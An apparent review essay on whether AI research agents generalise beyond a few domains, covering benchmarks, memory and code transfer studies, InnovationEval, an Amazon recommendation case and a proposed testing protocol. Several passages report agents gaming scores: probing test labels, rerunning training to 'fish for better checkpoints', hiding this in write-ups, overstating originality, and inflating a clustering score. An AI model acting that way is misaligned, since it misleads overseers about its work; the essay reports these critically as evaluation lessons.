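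Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers on a scale where 3 means equal quality. The overall average was 3.0, with 3.5 for the range of experiments and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. An automated reviewer from Stanford, which ScientistTwo had not used during its work, accepted 69% of the papers on ICML problems and 97% of the human spotlight papers they started from. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on this reviewer alone.

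Results on open problems have been much less encouraging. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that writes ScientistTwo's code, started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering, but neither of its two papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and the agent used a different harness from ScientistTwo's. Still, the contrast with ScientistTwo's 86 successes suggests that starting from a finished paper with working code helps considerably.

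### Whether the same agents lead everywhere

*ResearchClawBench* (2026) tested eight agents on 40 tasks from ten sciences. Claude Code had the highest average score, 21.5, and came first on 12 tasks. That is more than the five or so expected if all eight agents were equally good, but less than the majority expected if one agent were simply better at research than the others.

A task that was hard for one agent was usually hard for the others, while the ranking of the agents varied much more from task to task. Correlations between the scores of each pair of agents across the 40 tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, with a median of 0.77. Choosing the best agent for each task would apparently have raised the average score only from 21.5 to 25.8.

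The best base model also varied by field. When the models ran in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score but led only in neuroscience, while the older Opus 4.6 led in astronomy, earth science, energy and mathematics. Each field has about four tasks, so these leads could easily change in a rerun.

Similarly, two search strategies in FML-bench, the greedy loop and the tree search, performed almost equally well on average but did better on different tasks, even though they used the same base model. An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which agent to use in a new domain. Knowing how hard the domain is for other agents may be more helpful.

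### Which tasks agents do well

Most benchmarks contain tasks that researchers have cleaned up, but OpenAI has also measured how agents perform on research tasks that its staff give them in their daily work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

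With a gap this large, an overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The same agent, with these two rates, would succeed 74% of the time if nine-tenths of its work were monitoring, and 30% if nine-tenths were serving code. Staff also decide which tasks to hand over, and they may keep those they expect an agent to fail.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight open-ended AI research tasks to test how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carries out the experiments. The human reference was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this reference, so it would need about 43 processor-hours of experiments where the best expert needed 100.

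This result seems to conflict with MLS-Bench, where agents lacked the judgement to plan experiments and learn from them. The base models explain at least part of the difference, since Lyu and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries. The tasks also differ, and a model that wastes less compute than an expert on a question someone has already posed may still struggle to invent a method that works in three settings.

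Agents also seem to have trouble deciding what to measure. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a Synthetic Sciences benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and access to H100 processors, and had to design their own experiments and evaluation measures. All five models fell below the target. AlphaLab's agent had the same difficulty with exchange rates, choosing a score that turned out to be mostly noise.

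The studies suggest that agents tend to succeed when they start with code that already runs, have a test that someone else has built, and can make improvements by tuning or combining known techniques. AlphaLab's kernel, pretraining and traffic tasks had most of these features. No study has varied the features one at a time with the same agent, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### What newer base models have changed

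The success rates in these studies can't be treated as a trend over time. AIRS-Bench (4 in 20) and ScientistTwo (86 in 107) differ in starting code, budget, choice of problems and definition of success, as well as base model. Comparisons on similar tasks are more informative.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The true progress was larger if staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and smaller if staff learned which tasks to avoid. In TasteVal, which keeps the tasks fixed, the models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is roughly a tenfold increase over the ten months to October, which would put the best models of December 2025 at about a quarter of the leading experts' efficiency.

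Agents are improving so fast that most of the absolute scores here go out of date within months. AIRS-Bench's original agents and the five models in the full MLS-Bench comparison are now several generations old, so a low score from them is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The differences between tasks may last longer. OpenAI's agents have improved rapidly, but in the same report they still succeed three times as often on monitoring as on serving code.

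## Direct tests of transfer to new problems and settings

In most of the larger task sets, an agent starts each problem afresh, so its success rate can't show whether lessons carry over between problems. Other studies test transfer directly by moving an agent's notes, its rewritten code or a training method it discovered to a new problem, then comparing results with and without the transferred material.

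### Keeping an agent's memory between tasks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of an agent on nine series of machine-learning tasks. One copy kept its conversation history and files from task to task, while the other started every task with a new session and an empty workspace. Both had the same base model, data and time limit, usually 30 minutes per task. Each series had three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks or predicting different targets from the same table of data.

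The researchers put all test scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the final solutions. They also calculated a search score, which is the best test score so far, averaged over the whole time limit. The best score counts as zero until the agent submits a valid solution.

| Base model | Final score without memory | Change in final score with memory | Change in search score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
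| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Memory raised the search score of all five models, but only Sonnet 4.6, the weakest without memory, ended with clearly better solutions. The search score strongly rewards a quick start. With memory, Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Having a solution that scores about 73 for those 9.2 minutes, instead of nothing, would be worth

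73 × 9.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 22 points

which is about as large as Kimi's whole gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of a faster start and a better first solution, no agent did better with memory than without it. Memory helped the agents get going, but there is no sign that it made them better at improving a solution.

The head start also faded. Averaged over the five models, the agents with memory led by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit and by 1.2 points at the end. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one series, the benefit to both the final and search scores shrank as the limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. An AlphaLab campaign lasts for hours, so such a head start would probably matter little there.

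Another experiment tested whether the content of the memory mattered. Agents started every session fresh on a series of energy forecasting tasks, but some received cards with findings, evidence and recommendations from earlier sessions. The cards came either from earlier tasks in the same series or from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds led to similar final gains over no cards. If those gains are real, they must come largely from general advice about running experiments, not from lessons about energy data. Related cards gave three of the four models better first solutions than unrelated cards, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered their search scores. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker family of models, much as AlphaLab's playbook ruled out Muon.

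Most of these comparisons were run only once. Qin and colleagues repeated the main one three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gains in search score differed by up to 7.1 points between runs, which is more than two of the five models each gained on average. The tasks in each series were also closely related, so even the clear gains are not evidence that working on kernel tasks would help with traffic tasks.

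Studies outside machine-learning research have tested transfer between less similar tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents received insights from other coding benchmarks and improved by 4.0% to 8.3% on four of six benchmarks, compared with agents that had no memory. Some of that gain could come from general advice. In *REINS* (2026), rules learned in a different driving environment initially made a driving planner perform worse. The planner recovered when it could add new rules, but not when the researchers froze the old ones.

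### Carrying over an agent's code or training

An agent can also learn by rewriting its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programs in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. They let these programs improve at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and at writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the resulting programs to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

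Each version had 50 rounds to improve its grading, with the meta agent frozen. The table gives median gains over five runs, where 1 would mean going from no correct grades to all correct:

| What came from the earlier domains | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This experiment has the control group that most claims of generality lack, and it separates skill at a task from skill at improving programs. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier work, the meta agents had developed a tool for tracking scores and a file for storing conclusions and plans, both useful in any domain.

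The 0.0 for a fresh start probably makes the effect look larger than it is. The original program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the base model could not grade mathematics. After 50 rounds, the untrained meta agent had apparently still not fixed the format in most runs. Some of the 0.63 may therefore come just from producing answers that the evaluator could read.

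In a longer test of 200 rounds, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing. The transferred programs reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in Qin and colleagues' experiments, most of the initial advantage disappeared over time.

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained the base model itself on nine machine-learning tasks, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned good scores. They report that the resulting agent, with only 7 billion parameters, performed about as well as agents built on much larger models such as GPT-5, and that its skills generalised across tasks. Measuring how much the training transferred requires testing the same small model on other tasks before and after training, since comparing it with larger models can't show this.

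Nine is a small number of tasks for a claim about generality, but this kind of training is slow. Tests for ordinary software finish in seconds, whereas *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that running an agent's code on a machine-learning task takes nearly 200 seconds on average.

### Testing discovered methods on other data

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has run two studies in which agents discovered training methods and researchers then tried those methods elsewhere. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker model that makes mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

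gap recovered = (new method − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

On a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, but they could submit predictions for the test data without limit. Wen and colleagues found agents trying many random seeds to pick the luckiest, and working out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The agents were in effect using the test data in their search, so success on other data is more convincing than the 0.97.

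The researchers applied two of the discovered methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, tuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The agents' best method worked on both new datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's judgement before training, which was much poorer on code. It is likely to fail on other tasks where that initial judgement is poor.

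When agents worked directly on the mathematics dataset, they found that the most common answer to a question was often the correct one. Shortcuts like this also raised scores on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data, so harder test questions of the same kind would not have been enough to test transfer.

In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. As in MLS-Bench, the score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark.

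The researchers hid one more benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model. The selected methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. AlphaLab's agents also optimised only one score in each domain.

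On the visible benchmarks, which guided the search, the best methods closed 96% of the distance to a perfect score for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy. Results on the hidden benchmarks are measured against no treatment, which is a weak baseline. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the visible benchmarks, but those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' scores were the best of about 150 attempts.

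### From small models to larger ones

Agents usually search on small models because experiments on them take less compute, so a discovery is most valuable if it also works on large ones. Chen and colleagues reran their selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains persisted for all ten behaviours. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, which makes the result stronger. But for six of the ten behaviours, the larger model was at most twice the size of the original.

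Transfer was less successful when Wen and colleagues made a much bigger jump, trying one of their agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which of the weak model's labels are probably wrong, and it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiments. On Sonnet it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out Sonnet's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of prompting it to choose between replies. The data and training system also changed, so the failure can't be attributed to scale alone.

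Karpathy's autoresearch results are more encouraging for pretraining. His agent's improvements to a 12-layer model also cut a 24-layer model's training time by 11%. That is the combined effect of several changes, and some of them may have contributed nothing at the larger size.

Karpathy's test and Chen and colleagues' test both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger tests need a lot of computing time. OpenRSI, a research community, has previewed a benchmark whose pretraining task covers models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One run takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, enough for about 55,000 of AlphaLab's 20-minute training runs.

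### When the base model already knows a good answer

An agent can also look general because its base model was trained on good solutions from every domain in the test. Suppose one agent can work out a good forecasting model from the data, while another only recalls which designs won in published comparisons. Both may do well on traffic data, and also on kernels and pretraining if those fields have an equally rich literature. Their results would differ in a domain with no published good solution, but AlphaLab's three domains all have large public literatures, so adding more like them would not help to tell the two agents apart.

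The agents in Anthropic's study of bad behaviour relied heavily on known approaches: 98% of the methods they proposed against sycophancy followed the same published idea, and 95% of those against power seeking used one established family of training techniques. These agents had searched the literature, so the similarity doesn't show how much the base model remembered. Neither Recursive's restart from weaker code nor Prime Intellect's ban on internet access could remove what the base models already knew, so memory is hard to rule out in those studies too.

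Qin and colleagues replaced the names of public datasets with neutral labels so that their agents would not recognise them. This makes a remembered solution harder to use, though a model might still recognise a dataset by its size or number of sensors. It is more reliable to use a problem whose solution became public after the base model's training cutoff.

### InnovationEval and the unseen paper

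Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, took this approach with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test problem came from a recent paper on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model on its own earlier mistakes. The institute gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

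Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%. Even this gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

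Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a deliberate use of the selection effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups presented their methods as more original than they were. A reader who relied on these write-ups would have concluded that both agents had succeeded.

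While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also reran Fable 5 with the full text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

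Astra's result shows how prior knowledge can be mistaken for research ability. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Astra was much better at inventing training methods. The other attempts show that knowing the idea was not enough, because the agents also had trouble making it work.

InnovationEval's main limit is that it covers a single innovation. An agent that could match half of all such papers would still fail on a given paper half the time, so one failure reveals little about its overall success rate. SDPO was also published after it had worked. Many human teams with the same starting point and 3,000 processor-hours might not have found anything as good, but nobody has measured how many would. The test involves training a language model after pretraining, so it provides little information about kernels or forecasting.

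The agents may also look so much weaker on InnovationEval than on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem because the human baselines differ. On the weak-to-strong problem they had to beat a week's tuning of known methods, whereas InnovationEval compared them with a successful new idea. InnovationEval also dates quickly, because it is no longer a fair test for any model that has read the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye plan to expand the method and repeat it, which would need a new unseen paper for each generation of models.

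### Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

In commercial use, the new setting is often a company's own product. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which Amazon engineers applied Karpathy's loop to two parts of a book recommendation system. One part places books in a mathematical space so that books bought by the same customers are close together. The other sorts books into a hierarchy of groups. The two projects included more than 220 experiments in total, and an experiment on the first part cost about 760 times as much as one on the second.

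The first project used *Recall@6*, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to one that the customer has already bought. Four weeks of manual engineering had reached 3.79%. The agents' best results rose in stages:

| Set-up | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the training code | 4.17% |
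| With a second agent that repairs code before each run | 5.48% |
| With a third agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% |

The last figure is 1.82 times the engineers' result, but it comes from the best of the 11 dates on which Chandran and colleagues tested the model. The average over those dates, 6.18% or 1.63 times the engineers' result, is the better estimate. The table also can't show how much each extra agent contributed, because the stages ran in sequence and later ones built on more experiments.

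In one experiment, the agent improved coverage without being asked to. The engineers' version could place only the 17% of books with enough purchase data. The agent found this limit in the data statistics and added a method that placed the rest by their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. A loop that optimised only Recall@6 would not have rewarded this change.

In the second project, the main score, which measures how similar the books in each group are, rose from 0.348 to 0.735. The largest jump came from the agent's early changes to the architecture, which held up when the engineers re-tested them on more data. The later changes of direction came from people. The agent also found that it could raise the score by creating ever more groups, many with a single book, until the engineers added limits.

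The project also shows that an agent can fail to apply a lesson recorded in its instructions. The instructions stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and that the agent should not try it again, but the agent did so at least six times.

Chandran and colleagues argue that the problems they encountered are general, because four of their five types of failure occurred in both projects despite the difference in cost. But both projects concern book recommendations at one company, and their harnesses differed. The first used three agents, while the second used one that people redirected between runs.

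All of Amazon's reported gains come from stored data, and tests with customers were still under way. Such gains don't always carry over to live use. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that improved two production ranking models, keeping 10 of 64 changes on one and 5 of 43 on the other. The loop's developers took this as their first evidence that the approach generalises. They later found that the offline gains did not reliably carry over, because the score gave too much weight to cases where the user's click was easy to predict. By contrast, *RecEvolve* (2026) reports that an autonomous loop produced versions of a mature recommendation model that improved results with live users.

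## What a few domains can prove, and how to design a better test

AlphaLab beat its main baseline in all three headline domains. Suppose someone had drawn those domains at random from all the places where people might want to use the agent. If its true success rate were p, the chance of three successes out of three would be p³. An agent that succeeds half the time would manage this once in eight tries, so a perfect record in three domains can't rule out a rate of 50%. The usual 95% lower bound is the rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

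lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of domains. The bound rises slowly:

| Successes | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the success rate | 37% | 74% | 90% |

Even if the domains had been drawn at random, three successes would be compatible with an agent that fails in most domains. If the exchange-rate campaign counts as a failure, AlphaLab's record is three successes in four domains, and the lower bound on its success rate falls to 25%.

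The calculation also needs a definition of success. Almost any agent can improve on a weak starting program, so a success rate by that standard is not very informative. A stricter standard would require a lead over the greedy loop that is too large to explain by luck. By that standard, AlphaLab has one clear success (traffic) and one doubtful case (pretraining). Kernels can't be judged this way because nobody ran the greedy loop there.

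### How developers choose their domains

Developers choose domains where a computer can score results quickly and cheaply, so their sample isn't random and excludes most research from the start. Hogan and colleagues accept this limit when they say such systems should help in fields with objective measures that are easy to evaluate.

In a July 2026 note on how to measure agents' skill at optimisation, METR lists criteria for a good test problem, including a well-defined score, steady past progress and verification that takes few resources. It warns that these criteria narrow the scope and could make agents look more useful than they are. It also warns that public reports of agents' contributions are biased towards successes and so are hard to generalise from.

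Selective reporting can have a large effect even if every published result is correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of all domains. If its developers try three domains and publish every result, they have a 12.5% chance of reporting three successes. If they try six and publish the best three, the chance is 66%.

Forecasting research shows how much the choice of data can matter. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then examined how the rankings changed when only some of the datasets were reported. By selecting four datasets, a typical number for a paper, a researcher could make any one of six methods look like the best and any one of ten look like one of the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%. Researchers can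 also produce misleading rankings unintentionally, if they choose a few datasets for convenience and those happen to suit their method.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets, makes the point with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of each time series before comparing them. The method beat the ordinary comparison on all twenty chosen datasets but was no improvement on the collection as a whole. An outsider who saw only the twenty results could not tell whether the researchers had picked the datasets before or after computing the results.

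The AlphaLab paper has a milder version of this problem. It reports its poor exchange-rate results in an appendix, but it has no table of results for the two electricity campaigns, which cost about $190 and $200, as much as the headline campaigns. The suspected data leaks may justify leaving out the scores, but a campaign that ends without a trustworthy score is still relevant to how often the agent works.

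### Why more runs don't replace more domains

Repeating a campaign shows how much luck affects the result in that domain. It provides no information about domains that nobody has tried. If researchers draw K domains at random and run the agent R times in each, the variance of its average score is:

variance of the average = τ²/K + σ²/(K × R)

The symbol τ stands for the spread (standard deviation) of the agent's true performance between domains, and σ for the spread between runs in the same domain. Extra runs reduce only the second term. Suppose that τ is 10 points, σ is 5 points and there is enough money for 15 runs:

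| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 domains, 5 runs each | 100/3 + 25/15 = 35.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 domains, 3 runs each | 100/5 + 25/15 = 21.7 | 4.7 |
| 15 domains, 1 run each | 100/15 + 25/15 = 8.3 | 2.9 |

With three domains, the standard error would be 5.8 even with unlimited runs. Four domains with one run each would lower it to 5.6.

AlphaLab's results suggest that the gap between τ and σ in this example is realistic. With GPT-5.2, AlphaLab beat the greedy loop by 5% in pretraining and 21% on traffic, and the standard deviation of these two leads is 11 percentage points. Repeated pretraining campaigns varied by about 2.5%. Two domains are far too few to estimate τ properly, but the difference between them is much larger than the variation between runs.

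In practice, a new domain costs more than another run, because someone has to build and check an evaluator. If preparing a domain costs C times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per domain is:

R = (σ/τ) × √C

With the figures above, a domain justifies two runs if preparing it takes as much of the budget as 16 runs, and one run if preparing it takes as much as four. Some runs must be repeated anyway to estimate σ.

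The formula applies to claims about domains in general. Testing only whether AlphaLab beats a greedy loop on one traffic dataset requires repeated runs on that dataset. The formula also assumes the domains are independent. Two ways of training small language models count for less than two unrelated domains, because an agent that is good at one will probably be good at the other. Adding domains also doesn't remove the bias if the developers keep choosing ones that suit their agent.

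### Combining unlike scores

Averaging results across domains requires comparable scores. AlphaLab reports that, with GPT-5.2, its system made kernels 4.4 times as fast, reduced bits per byte by 22% and reduced forecasting error by 23%. The same speedup can be expressed as a 340% increase in speed or a 77% reduction in running time. The average improvement across the three results is 128% with the first figure and 41% with the second.

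Converting every result to a reduction from its baseline doesn't make the results comparable across domains. The baselines are a compiler, a single model call and last week's traffic, and there is no reason to think they are equally hard to beat. The possible gains also differ, because hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, while text and traffic contain some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows exactly how much.

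Several methods avoid averaging the raw scores:

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | The agent's position among those tested | Ignores the size of a lead and changes when another agent joins |
| Win rate against a fixed baseline | The share of domains where the agent beats the baseline | Ignores the size of a lead |
| Share of the human gap closed | How far the agent gets from the baseline to a human result | Needs human results of similar quality in every domain |
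| Average ratio to a baseline | How much the agent reduces the baseline's error | Makes sense only if all the scores are of the same kind |

These methods can rank the same agents differently. Suppose agent A closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the human gap in three domains, while agent B closes 45%, 45% and 90%. Agent A does better in two of the three domains, but B closes 60% of the gap on average and A only 37%.

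The share of the gap closed is the easiest measure to interpret, but it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the best human script beats the baseline by 0.01 bits per byte and runs vary by 0.025, an agent could seem to close 250% of the gap through luck. The measure also equates a week of human work in one domain with years of public competition in another.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, combine results from 100 forecasting tasks in two ways. Their win rate is the chance that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a random task. Because this depends on which other models are in the comparison and ignores the size of a win, they add a skill score:

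skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, as in AlphaLab's traffic task. If a model crashes or runs out of time, it receives the baseline's error for that task, so a developer can't raise the score by leaving out failures. The method works because every task is a forecast. It would be less meaningful if the tasks included both kernels and forecasts, since halving a kernel's running time may be much easier than halving a forecasting error.

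Shchur and colleagues estimate uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. They draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, allowing repeats, recalculate the comparison, and do this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. But this method fails with only three domains. If an agent won in all three, it would win in every resample, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The bound of 37% better describes what we can conclude from three wins.

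For domains as different as AlphaLab's, the win rate against a fixed baseline is the safest summary, provided the baseline is strong and the raw scores appear alongside the win rate.

### What the no free lunch theorem does and doesn't rule out

A well-known mathematical result might seem to show that no research agent can be general. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This is the *no free lunch theorem*. A problem here is a function f that gives every candidate solution a score, and an algorithm tests candidates one at a time without repeating any. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any possible sequence of m scores:

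Σ P(scores | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(scores | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every possible function f. A small case shows why they are equal. Suppose three candidate programs, X, Y and Z, each either work or don't, which gives eight possible combinations. An algorithm that tests X and then Y finds a working program in six of the eight. An algorithm that tests X and uses the result to choose between Y and Z also succeeds in six, because when all eight combinations are equally likely, the result for X contains no information about the other two.

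Almost all the functions in the theorem's average are patternless, with scores that look like random noise, but real problems have patterns. In pretraining, a small change in the learning rate usually changes the loss only slightly, and a technique that helps one model often helps a similar one. An algorithm that exploits such patterns can beat another in every domain people care about without contradicting the theorem. A language model can also use the task description and the code to partly predict the scores before it tests anything.

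The theorem does show that an agent's advantage must come from a match between its methods and the problems it works on. Success in three domains is therefore evidence about a fourth only if the fourth has similar patterns. Developers who claim that an agent generalises should say which domains they mean, for example "optimisation problems that a computer can score within two hours and that have a large published literature".

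### How architecture search fared outside computer vision

Neural architecture search, an older way to automate machine-learning research, has already been tested this way. Researchers had developed its methods mostly on standard image collections, so *NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten tasks to test whether the methods worked elsewhere. Besides one ordinary image-classification task, these included recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, predicting the flow of a fluid, detecting heart disease and finding cosmic rays in telescope images.

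They compared the search methods with a Wide ResNet, a standard image network whose structure stayed fixed. One version used default settings. Another tuned its settings with as much computing time as the best-known search method, DARTS, needed for its search and final training. The table shows the error on four of the tasks, averaged over three runs (lower is better):

| Task | Fixed network, default settings | Fixed network, tuned | DARTS |
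|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (% wrong) | 23.4 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| Images projected onto a sphere (% wrong) | 85.8 | 75.5 | 48.2 |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.026 |
| Hand gestures (% wrong) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 17.7 |

DARTS also did much better than the fixed network at predicting distances within proteins. Someone who had tested it only on spherical images, fluid flow and proteins would have reported large wins on all three. However, it made 2.6 times as many errors on hand gestures as a network that needed no search, and it failed badly at classifying sounds.

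The pattern of failures would have been hard to predict, because a method can fail in a domain that seems similar to one where it succeeded. Gesture and sound recognition both require one label for a two-dimensional input, as image classification does, so they look closer to the original use of DARTS than fluid flow does.

Across all ten tasks, DARTS still had the best median rank of the general search methods. A good average can thus hide failures that would matter a great deal to a user. Tu and colleagues therefore also plotted, for each method, the share of tasks on which its error stayed within a given multiple of the best method's. This plot distinguishes an error 2.6 times too high from one only slightly too high, while a ranking could treat them alike.

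DenseNAS, the less compute-intensive search method that Tu and colleagues tested, was hardly better than the default network overall, and choosing its designs at random worked about as well as using its search algorithm. They advised people with little computing power to use the fixed network instead.

They also tested whether good designs transfer. For two of the new tasks, they trained all 15,625 networks in a standard search space. The networks that did best on one image collection tended to do best on others, but the networks' ranking on images was unrelated to their ranking on gestures or fluid flow. Transfer between image collections therefore did not predict performance on these two tasks, although it had seemed to show that the designs were generally good.

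Language-model agents are less restricted than architecture search methods. They can choose a different kind of network or look up what specialists use, so they might avoid some of the same failures. But architecture search also looked more general than it was until researchers tested it on a wider range of tasks.

### A protocol for testing generality

A better test would follow seven steps.

1. Freeze the agent. The developers publish its code, prompts, built-in adapters and base-model version before they know the test domains, and make no changes afterwards. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, propose that the more general a claim is, the more the test should differ from what the developers worked on. A claim about one task needs new examples of that task, while a claim of full generality needs new domains. They reviewed 17 agent benchmarks. Two were meant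 to test fully general agents, and neither held back any domains or planned to. Their case study shows what can go wrong. The leading agent on a benchmark of web tasks had built-in procedures for that benchmark's own websites, such as how to construct the address of a user's profile, and these would be useless on other sites.

2. Fix the list of domains in advance. Someone other than the developers writes down the rules for inclusion, lists every domain that meets them, draws the test set at random and publishes it before the first run. A similar practice exists in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of a game that its developers didn't know about and has to play without any changes to its code. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by moving each version unchanged between environments. It also describes an earlier study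 that ran five agent designs with five base models on six benchmarks. That study added software to connect each agent to each benchmark but no help with the tasks.

3. Hide the test data. Neither the agents nor their developers see the final scores until they have chosen a solution. Data that became public after the base model's training cutoff are best. Shchur and colleagues require anyone who submits a pretrained forecasting model to declare which test datasets overlap with its training data. They rely on honesty because no dependable way exists to detect the overlap automatically.

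4. Include a specialist and a simple method at equal cost, counting processor time as well as model fees. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, so a comparison of model fees alone would have missed most of the spending.

5. Repeat some runs, and re-measure each winner. METR found that the gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when it ran their final scripts again.

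6. Log all human help, including the hours people spend on evaluators, prompts and restarts. Even brief help can change a result completely. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

7. Report every domain. A crash, an invalid score or an abandoned campaign counts as a failure, and the report gives the reason.

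METR's note also compares agents with people at equal cost, using an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour to make the speedrun script 1% faster, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. In runs that cost up to $10,000, Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

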